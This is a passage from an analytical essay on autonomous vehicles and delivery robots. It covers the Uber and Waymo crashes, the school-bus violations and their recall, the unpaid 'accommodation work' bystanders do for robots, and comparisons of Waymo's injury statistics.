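NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* states that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians" (quoted in Fortune, 2019). According to the more precise final report, the software never assumed that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk intended to cross, but it could predict a crossing from that person's movement if it kept recognising them as a pedestrian. It never recognised Herzberg as one. The missing assumption about jaywalkers was therefore only part of the problem, and the discarded history of her movement probably mattered at least as much.

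The software determined 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking in such an emergency, in case of a false alarm, and to leave the operator to act. If full braking could no longer prevent the crash after that second, the software would only slow the car gently and sound an alert. Braking fully as soon as it detected the emergency would have cut the impact speed from 39 miles an hour to roughly 20, assuming the brakes reached full force instantly.

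The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. It also listed Herzberg's conduct as a factor, because she had crossed outside a crosswalk, in violation of Arizona law, while methamphetamine was probably impairing her judgment.

Uber had good reason to expect someone to cross there. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators had occasionally met people crossing away from crosswalks and were trained to watch for them. Uber relied on these employees to compensate for software that handled jaywalkers badly. In safety engineering, designers are expected to plan for other people's reasonably foreseeable behaviour, including mistakes and rule-breaking. The NTSB concluded that crossing away from a crosswalk "should be an anticipated safety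 risk" for anyone testing in a city.

Before the crash, four signs on the central reservation already told pedestrians to use the crosswalk 380 feet away, but a decorative brick pattern there looked like a path. Afterwards, the city replaced the bricks with rocks that are hard to walk on and added more signs. Uber changed its software to keep an object's history when the object's label changed, and to be able to predict that a pedestrian would cross anywhere. When Uber simulated the crash with the new software, the car recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and stopped in time. The simulation is weak evidence that the car would stop for the next unusual pedestrian, because Uber's engineers already knew what had gone wrong with this one. But a software change can protect people on every street where the cars drive, whereas the rocks discourage crossing at only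 one spot.

### Design first, warnings last

ISO 12100, the international standard on the general principles of machine safety, ranks three kinds of protective measures. Designers should first make the machine itself safer, for example by slowing it down or removing a sharp edge. They should then add guards and other protective devices against the hazards that remain. Information for users, such as warnings, manuals and training, comes last and can't make up for skipping the earlier steps. Road vehicles have their own standards, but the same reasoning applies to them. A slower machine also protects people who make mistakes, including those who miss a warning, misunderstand it or fail to act on it.

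Bystanders get little information about the machines around them. A machine's owner can read the manual, take a course or decide not to buy it. A pedestrian gets at most a horn or a light on the car, a second or two before she has to act. In the Tempe crash, the only alert sounded inside the car, for the operator, 0.2 seconds before the impact.

Uber also switched off the Volvo's factory-installed automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians, whenever its own software was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Uber and Volvo solved these engineering problems after the crash. Volvo's simulations suggest that the factory system might have prevented the collision or made it less severe. With that system off and braking suppressed in emergencies, Herzberg's protection depended on the operator,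 who was watching her phone.

### Writing the assumptions down

No car can be safe regardless of what other people do. An oncoming driver could swerve across the centre line at the last moment, and the only complete defence against that is to stay off two-way roads. In 2017, Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driving systems, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of mathematical rules for what a careful car must do. They aimed for a car that would never cause a collision, which is a weaker guarantee than never being in one. Even this guarantee holds only if other people's behaviour stays within stated limits.

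The best-known rule concerns a car that follows another in the same lane. It has to keep far enough back to stop safely even if the car ahead suddenly brakes as hard as the designer assumes it can. The rule makes pessimistic assumptions about the following car too. During its response time $\rho$ it may still be accelerating, at up to $a$, and afterwards it may brake at only $b_{\min}$. The car ahead may brake at up to $b_{\max}$. If the following car's speed is $v_r$ and the front car's is $v_f$, the smallest safe gap is

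$$d_{\min} = \max\left(0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right)$$

This is the distance the following car covers before it starts to brake, plus its braking distance, minus the braking distance of the car ahead.

Suppose both cars are going 25 miles an hour. The following car takes half a second to respond, may accelerate at 2 metres per second squared in that time, and then brakes at 4. If its designer assumes that the car ahead can brake at up to 8, the gap must be at least 16.6 metres. If the designer assumes a limit of 6, the gap shrinks to 14 metres and traffic flows a little better, but a driver ahead who brakes at 8 to avoid a dog may be hit from behind. The designer who chooses 6 is in effect asking that driver, without her knowledge, not to brake so hard.

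For a person standing in the lane, $v_f$ is zero, and if the car doesn't accelerate, the formula becomes the ordinary stopping distance. People who might be hidden are harder to deal with. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety requires extra care where the view is limited, but to decide how fast the car may go there, a designer has to assume how fast someone could emerge. If a child has 1.5 metres to cover between the edge of a parked van and the car's path, she takes 0.75 seconds at 2 metres per second and about 0.38 seconds at 4 metres per second. If the designer assumed that nobody would emerge faster than 2 metres per second, the car could hit a sprinting child without breaking any of its rules.

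IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard from the engineers' association IEEE, extends this approach to other safety models. For common traffic situations, it lists the assumptions a model must include, such as how fast other road users may travel, how hard they may brake and how long they take to respond. It doesn't set the numbers, so two companies can both follow it while demanding different amounts of care from pedestrians.

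A written assumption is much better than one left implicit in the code. Engineers can compare an assumed running speed with recordings of real children, and a regulator can ask why the company chose it. If Uber had had to write down how fast a pedestrian might cross away from a crosswalk, someone would probably have noticed that its software didn't expect pedestrians to cross there at all. That wouldn't have stopped the software from changing its label for the woman the car hit, though, and a car may not apply its assumptions about pedestrians, however generous, to someone it has labelled a bicycle.

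### A child who can't be seen

Even a car that makes good assumptions about people needs distance to stop. At 25 miles an hour, a car that takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 14.5 metres. Half a second is more cautious than the tenth of a second in Andrew Ng's letter, and leaves some time for the software to confirm a detection and for the brakes to build up force.

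If a child appears 10 metres ahead, this car hits her at about 18 miles an hour, even though it responds exactly as designed. To stop in time, it has to be travelling at about 20 miles an hour or less when she appears. For a child who appears at distance $d$, with response time $\rho$ and braking $b$, the highest safe speed is

$$v = \sqrt{b^2\rho^2 + 2bd} - b\rho$$

| Child appears | Highest speed at which the car can stop |
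|---|---|
| 20 metres ahead | 30 mph |
| 10 metres ahead | 20 mph |
| 5 metres ahead | 12 mph |
| 1 metre ahead | 4 mph |

When a van hides a child and a car from each other, either of them can allow for it. The child can stop at the van's edge and look, or the car can slow down before it gets there. Slowing from 25 to 20 miles an hour adds about two seconds for every 100 metres of parked cars, and slowing to 12 adds nearly ten. Looking takes the child only a second or two, but she has to remember to do it every time. The car can also steer farther from the parked vehicles, which gives its sensors an earlier view into the gaps.

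The last row of the table shows why designers can't avoid making assumptions. A child could step out one metre ahead from behind any parked van, and a car that allowed for this everywhere would have to drive through the city at walking pace. Brad Templeton is right that hardly anyone would want that. But the risk varies from van to van, so a car can reasonably drive faster past a row of vans on an industrial estate at midnight than past a queue of parents outside a school at half past eight.

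### The child in Santa Monica

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes a collision outside an elementary school in Santa Monica at about half past eight one morning in January 2026. An empty Waymo robotaxi had just dropped off a passenger at the school and turned into a side street, where five cars were queuing in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last car on the side away from the robotaxi, went round the front, through the gap between the car and a large SUV, and hurried across the road. The robotaxi was going 17 miles an hour. It braked but hit her near its right headlight when she had come from its left and was almost past it. She had minor injuries and walked to the kerb.

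Waymo said in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its car detected her as soon as she began to emerge. According to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 miles an hour, whereas the robotaxi hit her at under 6. Waymo said the difference demonstrated its system's safety benefit.

Koopman objected to that comparison in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*. Waymo's model driver is unimpaired and always has her eyes on the conflict, so the comparison measures how quickly she reacts once the child is visible, not how fast she should have been driving before that. Koopman argued that a careful driver would already have slowed down with children, a crossing guard and a line of stopped cars in view. He also told Axios (*Robot vs. human*, 2026) that such a driver might have taken another route, and that young drivers have quicker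 reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

Waymo's own figures support him. The distance a car covers under steady braking is proportional to the difference between the squares of its starting and final speeds. That difference is 253 for a car slowing from 17 to 6 miles an hour and 225 for a car stopping from 15. If the girl had appeared at the same distance ahead of a car going 15, with the same reaction time and braking, the car would have stopped before it reached her. The speed limit was 15 miles an hour until about 40 feet before the point of impact, where it rose to 25.

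The result depends on Waymo's figure for the impact speed, and the NTSB has not yet published its own. If the car hit her at more than 8 miles an hour, starting at 15 would not have prevented the collision. Near misses also look easy to prevent in hindsight. The car was well under the legal limit, and nobody could have known that morning that 15 would be slow enough and 17 too fast.

The comparison with a human driver is even more sensitive to speed. If the car and the model driver both brake at 7 metres per second squared, Waymo's two impact speeds imply that the model driver starts braking only about 0.3 seconds after the car, a delay that matters less than how fast the model driver was going.

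| Attentive human driver's speed | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| 12 mph | She stops in time |
| 17 mph | 14 mph |
| 25 mph, the legal limit | 25 mph |

Waymo's car did better than a human who drives at 17 or 25 miles an hour, but worse than one who slows to 12. William Riggs fairly pointed out to KQED that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit in school zones, unlike many people, and that a faster car would have hurt the girl more. An average driver might well have done worse, but parents outside a school can reasonably expect more than average driving from a machine that never gets impatient. Driving at 12 instead of 17 past 100 metres of queuing cars would have added about five and a half seconds to an empty robotaxi's trip.

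It is also unclear why the car was going 17 mph. Its software may have slowed it because of the school, or it may still have been accelerating after the turn. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, told Axios that Waymo should release the video.

The official findings don't settle the dispute. The NTSB's preliminary account, released in March 2026, doesn't identify a cause. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* reported that the investigators had cleared the car of reckless behaviour, but the published account contains no such conclusion. Neither the NTSB nor NHTSA appears to have announced a final finding since.

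NHTSA opened its own investigation five days after the collision, separately from its inquiries into how Waymo's cars behave around school buses. In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the agency said it would examine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. It also plans to examine how Waymo intends its cars to drive near schools at drop-off and pick-up times, including whether they obey posted speed limits.

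## Who does the work of accommodating machines, and who cannot do it?

Designers who assume that people will get out of a robot's way are usually right. People step aside, wait a moment or move a bag. Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2023), in *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets*, call this accommodation work. These adjustments are small and unpaid, and people can make them only if they notice the machine, work out where it is going and are able to move.

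### Letting a robot through

Two of the researchers spent three days filming Starship's delivery robots in Milton Keynes and Northampton, England. The robots are knee-high boxes on six wheels and weigh about 35 kilograms. A window cleaner saw one coming, stopped work and made room. A person given that room would probably have hurried past, but the robot seemed to slow down. The cleaner said "Come on, then," told it to hurry up and gave it a little kick. A tally of attacks on robots might well include that kick, even though the cleaner had made way for the robot.

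In another clip, a restaurant worker putting out traffic cones around an open basement door pulled a trolley out of the robot's way three times and held back a cone until the robot had passed. This took about ten seconds, but the cones were there to keep people away from the door. Elsewhere, a pedestrian caught between a robot and a lamppost twisted sideways and lifted her bag.

Pedestrians constantly accommodate each other, and they are accommodated in return. Reeves, Pelikan and Cantarutti (2025), in *Opening Up Human-Robot Collaboration*, argue from the same fieldwork that encounters with robots are lopsided because people do so much of the work of making them go smoothly. Cheon and Shin (2026), in *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, studied two districts of Seoul where delivery robots had been running for more than a year. They found that people consistently gave way and the robots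 rarely did. The robots sounded a car horn or played a polite voice asking people to let them pass.

These studies show how people accommodate robots, but not how often, because the researchers picked out revealing moments. In England they also followed the robots with cameras, so the window cleaner may have been talking partly to them. Still, each person loses very little time. Suppose a robot passes 60 people on a delivery and each loses two seconds. Together they lose two minutes, worth about 67 cents at $20 an hour. Hardly anyone would complain about two seconds, so the customer and the company never hear about the combined delay.

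### Rescuing a robot

Some people do much more than step aside for robots. In Tallinn, Estonia, passers-by freed some of the many delivery robots that got stuck in heavy snow. *Sharing the Sidewalk* (Weinberg, Dwyer and colleagues, 2023) summarises a study by Dobrosovestnova and colleagues, who observed the robots for four days and collected comments from social media. Many people found the robots cute. Others complained that the public was giving the delivery companies free labour and that stuck robots kept blocking the pavement.

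"Free labour" sounds like a harsh term for a favour that people choose to do and often enjoy. Weinberg and colleagues observed a six-month trial of robots from the start-up Kiwibot in Pittsburgh in 2021. During the trial, a woman lifted a robot out of a crack, patted it and walked off smiling. Late in the trial, stuck robots began to sound a siren and display "HELP ME". A woman talking on her phone pushed one back onto the pavement with her foot, and the screen changed to "THANK YOU". She took a photograph and called it sweet.

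But the robot she helped was probably empty. Residents placed only nine orders during the trial, and Kiwibot simulated about 1,400 more to create encounters with pedestrians, so more than 99% of the trips had no customer. People on the street couldn't tell which deliveries were real. One woman, watching a robot that couldn't get past a vacuum hose, said she bet someone was missing their delivery. Dobrosovestnova and colleagues ask whether a robot that appeals for help manipulates people, and in Pittsburgh the appeal did rest partly on the false impression that a customer was waiting.

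A company can't count on bystanders being kind either. The city's records of the trial list seven people who kicked a robot and three who flipped one over or threw it into a dumpster. Many others just walked past, and one man posed his dog for a picture in front of a stuck robot.

### Stopping for no visible reason

People find it hardest to accommodate a machine when they can't tell what it is doing. A self-driving car that stops in the road may be yielding to someone, or it may be stuck. Other drivers wait to find out, then set off just as the car does, and everyone stops again. *Walking with Robots* (Brown, Pelikan and Broth, 2026) calls this the halting problem, a name Brown and others had already used in a study of self-driving cars in online videos.

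The new study looked for the same trouble indoors, in six hours of video of two floor-cleaning robots at a large European airport. One robot stopped directly in front of a couple and a mother with her child, who all stopped too. When they started to walk around it a few seconds later, it moved into the mother's path, and she had to pull the child along to get past in time. Another robot drove into a café queue. The customers moved apart to let it through, but it stayed where it was, turned its wheel one way and then the other, and finally went around them. In a third clip, a robot cleaned back and forth in front of a busy toilet entrance, forced a couple to snatch up their bags, and then stopped outside the door.

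Most of these delays lasted seconds, and the robots mostly avoided touching anyone. An engineer who counted only collisions would call these encounters a success, even though stopping isn't always safe for the people nearby. In one of the English videos, a delivery robot braked so suddenly at some markings on the ground that its back wheels came up, and the person walking behind it nearly fell over it.

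The airport's cleaners also had to look after the robots. When a robot got caught in a crowd of passengers leaving a plane, the cleaning supervisor drove it away by hand. Brown and colleagues accept that the robots save the cleaners time, but the cleaners now spend part of that time supervising the robots. They prefer to run the robots at night, when the gates are quieter. This is a good solution because it requires nothing of passengers and the airport can plan for it.

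### Police officers and stalled robotaxis

On 1 March 2026, a gunman in downtown Austin killed three people and injured 15. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that a Waymo blocked the street as paramedics tried to reach the scene, and the ambulance driver had to find another way. Within two minutes of reaching the car, a police officer got in and drove it into a parking garage. Officials said the obstruction hadn't significantly hindered the response.

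The officer could do this because Austin trains its emergency services to deal with driverless cars. San Antonio's police and firefighters have also had training, along with a quick-reference guide on how to reach the company and turn cars away from an incident. Dallas was still working out its procedures in March. Waymo contributes by offering training and publishing a guide, but the cities supply the officers, and an officer who is moving a robotaxi at a shooting can't do other work there at the same time.

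Robotaxis can also fail all at once, which human drivers hardly ever do. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled and in need of human help. This slowed the emergency services, according to NJDOT BPRC, a cycling and walking resource centre for New Jersey's transport department. Waymo explained that its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff, and that too many had done so at the same time. Checking with a person is a sensible precaution when one car has a problem, but it can block a city when every car has the same problem, because the requests pile up. If 50 staff each took a minute per request, 1,500 requests would take half an hour.

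Most call-outs are less dramatic. SFist's summary of a CNN investigation reports that San Francisco police often go to help stalled robotaxis, and that Waymo's staff have asked for welfare checks on passengers who didn't get out. Some were drunk and asleep, and a taxi driver would usually have woken them himself. Waymo says it has cut its emergency calls about passengers by more than half, which suggests that many were avoidable.

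Rules have begun to shift more of this work to the companies. Since the end of May 2026, Texas has required operators to get state authorisation and submit a plan for how emergency responders should deal with their cars. The plan makes the job easier, but firefighters still have to do it. Los Angeles officials back a bill that would penalise robotaxis for blocking traffic or emergency crews. Penalties would give companies a reason to prevent blockages, but they would repay the fire department only if the money went there. Many American cities already charge the owners of burglar alarms for repeated false call-outs, and they could bill robotaxi companies for rescues in the same way.

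A fair estimate of the work robotaxis create would also count the work they save. If they crash less often than human drivers, police and paramedics have fewer crashes to attend. Human drivers block ambulances too. None of these reports compares the call-outs with the crashes avoided.

### People who can't step aside

Most adults can step around a robot in a second, but a wheelchair user may not be able to get around it at all. One robot model in Seoul is about 55 centimetres wide and a wheelchair may be 70, so the two can't pass each other where a lamppost narrows the pavement to 1.2 metres. Someone on foot could step into the road for a moment, but the wheelchair user has to go back to the last dropped kerb unless the robot reverses.

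There is little evidence on how disabled people interact with pavement robots. Weinberg and colleagues rarely saw a disabled person near one in 25 hours of observation. They spoke to one woman in a wheelchair who had met a robot in a crosswalk, and she liked it. She rated it five out of five for safety because it stops when something is in its way and waits for the other party to move.

That is reassuring if the other party can move. During an earlier trial in Pittsburgh, a robot blocked a dropped kerb, which wheelchair users need to get out of the road. A robot that waits there for a wheelchair user to move first follows the rule that the woman in the crosswalk praised, but it leaves that person stranded in traffic. The city's disability task force raised a similar objection to electric scooters. Companies had up to an hour to move a scooter blocking a pavement, which the task force said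 was far too long for someone who couldn't get past.

Blind people can't see a robot ahead or read a request on its screen. A blind woman would learn from the recorded voice in Seoul that a robot was near, but not which way to move. A deaf man wouldn't hear the robot coming up behind him, and an older person who walks slowly couldn't have raced the cleaning robot as the mother at the airport did.

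Visitors are able to adapt but don't know how. Pittsburgh held ten public events about its robots, which could help residents but not someone who had arrived that morning. The robots also carried a code that people could scan for information, but it was on top, so people had to stand over a stopped robot to scan it. The observers never saw anyone scan the code.

Even an alert adult can get hurt. In October 2025, a delivery robot collided with a cyclist in a Jersey City bike lane, leaving him with a concussion and a broken collarbone. NJDOT BPRC reports that the robot appeared to be leaving the scene when a bystander stopped it.

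### Why traffic stops for a school bus

Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off with its red lights flashing. A child who walks around the front of a bus is as hard to see as one behind a parked van. An adult can pause at the edge of the bus and look, but a six-year-old may forget to, particularly if a parent is waiting on the other side of the road, and young children judge the speed of oncoming cars poorly. The law therefore requires drivers to wait until the bus switches off its lights and folds away its stop arm, even if they can't see any children, rather than depending on the child to be careful.

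This makes school buses an awkward precedent for Andrew Ng, who was asking pedestrians to be more careful. Drivers stop for school buses to protect children, who can't be relied on to protect themselves. The precedent better supports the opposite request, that driverless cars make allowances for children.

For much of the 2025–26 school year, Waymo's cars didn't reliably stop for school buses. In September 2025, one of them pulled out on the right side of a stopped bus in Atlanta, crossed in front of it near students who were getting off, and passed the stop arm on the other side, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). Waymo said that the bus had blocked a driveway the car was leaving, and that the lights and stop sign weren't visible from there, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. NHTSA opened an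 investigation in October. Because Waymo's cars were then covering about two million miles a week, NHTSA thought similar incidents had likely occurred.

Waymo's cars had illegally passed school buses, and many of the incidents were in Austin, where every school bus has cameras that record illegal passing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's account of one cause. Its software had a feature to keep the cars from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A release in August 2025 changed how the software predicted other vehicles' behaviour. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on, even though the bus had stopped so that children could cross.

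Waymo installed a software update across its fleet between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December. It believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The Austin school district counted five more violations in November after Waymo told it about the update. Some of those cars may not have had the update yet, but violations continued after the whole fleet had it.

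The district asked Waymo to take its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. NHTSA asked Waymo whether it would comply (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*), and Waymo did not agree to. In early December the district instead lent Waymo seven buses, a parking lot and its own staff for a four-hour test. Two or three more violations followed, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The district had a strong interest in helping, but Waymo could also have rented buses to test its cars.

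One violation happened even though the car had stopped correctly. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how, on 12 January, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus with its lights flashing. The car sent its remote staff the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five passenger vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo did.

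Human drivers break this law too. The Austin district now records just over 7,000 illegal passes a year, so Waymo's 24 by mid-January were under 1% of the total. That share is weak evidence of who drives better, because Waymo's cars are a small part of Austin's traffic. A fair comparison needs the number of stopped school buses its cars encountered, which NHTSA asked Waymo for in December 2025. Waymo told FOX 7 Austin that its cars have far fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do (*Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*). Even if that is true, an average over all pedestrians could hide a greater danger to the few getting off a bus.

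Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the district's police, complained that people tend not to reoffend after a ticket, whereas "the Waymos were not learning". By March 2026 the district had issued 25 tickets, and Waymo had paid each on time. A fleet makes more trips than any one driver, so some repeat violations are to be expected. But because the cars share software, one correction is supposed to fix all of them at once, and here the first correction wasn't enough.

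No child had been hit in these incidents by March. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since that month, which is encouraging, though schools were closed for part of that time. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a further inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles on 9 November because most of the incidents came after the company said it had finished installing the correction. The agency wants to know whether the correction was adequate and what caused the later violations.

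### Who would go without a beacon?

A radio beacon might seem to help the people who can't be relied on to look. If a child's parents put one in her school bag, a car could detect its signal and slow down while a bus still hid her from cameras, and she wouldn't have to remember anything.

A beacon would have to be accurate. A phone's satellite position is typically accurate to about five metres under open sky and worse between tall buildings, while a traffic lane is about 3.5 metres wide. A car often couldn't tell from a phone alone whether someone was on the pavement or in the road, and if it slowed for every doubtful signal, it would move very slowly on busy streets. Beacons are therefore more promising for a cyclist approaching a blind corner, where a car needs only a rough warning, than for pedestrians at the kerb.

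There would always be some people who aren't broadcasting their location to cars. Toddlers and many older people don't carry phones, visitors may have an incompatible device, batteries run out, and some people won't want to share their location. Whether these people are worse off than before depends on what the cars do when they receive no signal.

Suppose a car passes a row of parked vans at 12 miles an hour because somebody might step out. If it responds in half a second and brakes hard, it can stop for a child who appears five metres ahead. Now suppose nearly everyone carries a beacon, and the company lets the car drive at 20 where it receives no signal. If a child without a beacon appears at the same distance, the car hits her at about 19 miles an hour.

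Total injuries could still fall, for example if 95% of people carried beacons that cut their risk by 90%, while faster driving tripled the risk for everyone else.

| | Injuries per million crossings before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People with beacons (95%) | 10 | 1 |
| People without (5%) | 10 | 30 |
| Everyone | 10 | 2.5 |

Injuries fall by three quarters, and a company could truthfully advertise this. But the 5% of people without beacons, many of them children or old people, now suffer about 60% of the remaining injuries.

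A simple rule would prevent this. A car may slow down because it receives a signal, but it must never drive faster because it receives none. Regulators could check by switching off every beacon in a simulation and confirming that the car is as safe as it was before beacons existed. Under this rule, beacons would make the company's cars safer but not faster, which is a drawback for the company.

A device that people carry can make machines adapt to them, rather than requiring people to adapt to machines. At some crossings in Singapore, older and disabled people can tap a card to get a longer green light. They have to carry the card, but the traffic waits for them, and without it they still get the ordinary crossing time.

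### Disabled people who gain

Many disabled people have more to gain from driverless cars than anyone else. In 2015 Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, rode alone through Austin in a Google prototype with no steering wheel or pedals. Without such cars, people who can't drive depend on buses, relatives or taxis. Blind people have long complained that taxi and ride-hailing drivers turn them away because of their guide dogs, and driverless cars would avoid those refusals.

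The gains are uneven. The Jaguar that Waymo has used for most of its service has no ramp, so someone who can't leave her wheelchair can't use it. A driver can help a passenger to the door or fold her walking frame. Without a driver, she has to manage alone or bring someone.

Pavement robots could also help. Some Pittsburgh residents imagined them fetching food and medicine in bad weather for people who would rather not go out, although Kiwibot never ran its robots in snow or heavy rain. Hoboken, New Jersey, planned to use robots in summer 2026 to record where its pavements were obstructed or lacked dropped kerbs, so that it could make them more accessible. The same pavement repairs can help both robots and disabled people. In the Pittsburgh trial, Kiwibot found much of one neighbourhood too difficult for its robots because the pavements were cracked, blocked or missing, and a wheelchair user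 would have struggled there too.

These benefits are a strong argument against banning the machines, but a weaker one for asking other people to make way for them. A robotaxi that waits for a school bus can carry a blind passenger just as well. The interests of users and bystanders conflict only where caution makes a service so slow or expensive that the company withdraws it. A blind passenger might then lose her ride so that a wheelchair user can have a clear pavement. More often, a robot can back away from the dropped kerb and delay its customer by only a few seconds.

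## Do the injury figures show that bystanders are safer?

If driverless cars hit far fewer bystanders, that benefit would easily outweigh a few seconds' delay. In the United States, only Waymo has published enough data to test whether they do, because calculating a crash rate requires mileage as well as crash counts.

### Waymo's count

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo counts seven crashes that injured someone in collisions with pedestrians over that distance and estimates that human drivers would have had 93, a reduction of 93%. For cyclists, it counts nine such crashes against an expected 65, a reduction of 86%. Waymo (2026) used data ending three months earlier, covering 220 million miles, and reported reductions of 93% and 84%.

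Seven is a small count, and by chance it could easily have been four or twelve. If the estimate of 93 is right, the true reduction for pedestrians is probably between 84% and 97%.

The estimate of 93 is harder to assess. Waymo starts with the crashes that police recorded in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways, and divides them by the miles people drove there. It then gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its own cars drive most, since crashes are more common in dense areas. Finally, it multiplies the human rate by nearly one and a half because, according to a federal estimate, about 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police.

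The data on Waymo's own crashes come from the reports that NHTSA requires of every operator. The company counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, so it can't improve its record by blaming the other party. Waymo's staff do the analysis, but peer-reviewed journals have published their methods, and anyone can download the list of crashes. Carol Flannagan, who studies road safety at the University of Michigan, said in Waymo's June release that the consistency of the results across cities supports the conclusions.

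### The insurers' count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that car insurers fund, made and paid for a separate comparison. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), which has been submitted to a journal, compared 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles with 222 billion miles of human driving in the same urban areas between 2021 and 2024. Waymo still supplied its own mileage figures, and two of the authors had previously worked with Waymo researchers on a checklist for studies of this kind.

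Their method differs usefully from Waymo's, which estimates how many crashes people fail to report. They read the descriptions of the driverless cars' crashes and kept those that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported to the police. This left 64 crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars, at a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers.

The reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher, but that figure is based on two crashes in about 555,000 miles.

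San Francisco looks worse partly because the human figures there include Oakland and other surrounding areas, whereas Waymo's cars mostly stayed in the city. Waymo tries to correct for this by adjusting for location, which makes a very large difference. Its benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' figure for human drivers in the wider area is 1.27. The allowance for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5, which leaves a factor of about 3.6, probably mostly from location. Driving in a dense city is surely riskier per mile, but the comparison depends heavily on whether that correction is the right size.

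The insurers' study also provides very little evidence about people outside cars. It found one Waymo crash with a pedestrian and three with cyclists. Over the same distance, human drivers would have had about four with pedestrians and two and a half with cyclists. The study supports Waymo's claim that its cars crash less often overall, but it neither confirms nor refutes the claims about pedestrians and cyclists.

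Its human crash rates are still useful as a harsh test of Waymo's newer figures. The table applies them to all 271.3 million miles.

| | Waymo's crashes | Expected, Waymo's benchmark | Expected, no allowance for unreported crashes | Expected, whole urban areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 7 | 93 | 63 | 23 |
| Cyclists | 9 | 65 | 44 | 14 |

The last column is biased against Waymo because it includes suburban roads where hardly anyone walks and omits human crashes that nobody reported. Even by that comparison, Waymo's cars had 69% fewer pedestrian crashes, a gap too large to be luck. For cyclists, the reduction shrinks to about a third, which could be luck. The evidence that pedestrians are safer around Waymo's cars is therefore strong, though the 93% figure is less certain than it looks. The evidence for cyclists depends much more on Waymo's adjustments.

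The answer can also depend on which human drivers are in the comparison. Missy Cummings told The Frisc, a San Francisco news site, that driverless cars in California crashed about as often as ride-share drivers, who crash six times as often as ordinary drivers. Her data covered Waymo, Cruise and Zoox, and ended in November 2023, before Waymo had done most of its driving. A more recent report concluded that New York's for-hire drivers are safer than Waymo's cars. Andrew Miller, who writes the newsletter Changing Lanes, flatly rejects that conclusion. Taxi and ride-share drivers would be a good comparison, since robotaxis often replace them, but Waymo says no public data cover enough of their crashes and miles.

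### Who runs into whom

Most serious crashes involving Waymo's cars begin with someone else's mistake. Understanding AI reviewed 78 crashes that involved an injury or an airbag deployment. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind. In 12 more, someone hit a stopped Waymo from another direction, and in another 12, someone ran into a moving one. The reviewers relied largely on Waymo's own descriptions. Teoh and colleagues, who used the same kind of report, judged that Waymo's car was or may have been the main contributor in 10 of the 64 crashes they examined.

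The 48 rear-end crashes don't necessarily show that drivers can't predict when a Waymo will stop. Half of them happened while the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or a red light, where any driver should expect a stopped car. Rear-end crashes also make up a large share of Waymo's total because its cars have so few crashes of other kinds. At intersections, for instance, Waymo counts 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with the 404 it expected.

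The rate is more informative than the share. Teoh and colleagues found that other drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often than into human-driven ones, though with only 13 such crashes, the true difference could be zero. Waymo's larger count suggests a smaller difference. Waymo lists 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169 expected for human drivers, but doesn't say which car hit the other. Since each two-car rear-end crash has one car that is hit from behind, human drivers would have been hit in about half of the 169, or 85. In the insurers' study, Waymo's cars hit the other car in two of the 15 two-car cases. If the same proportion holds here, Waymo's cars were hit from behind about 76 times, compared with the 85 expected for human drivers.

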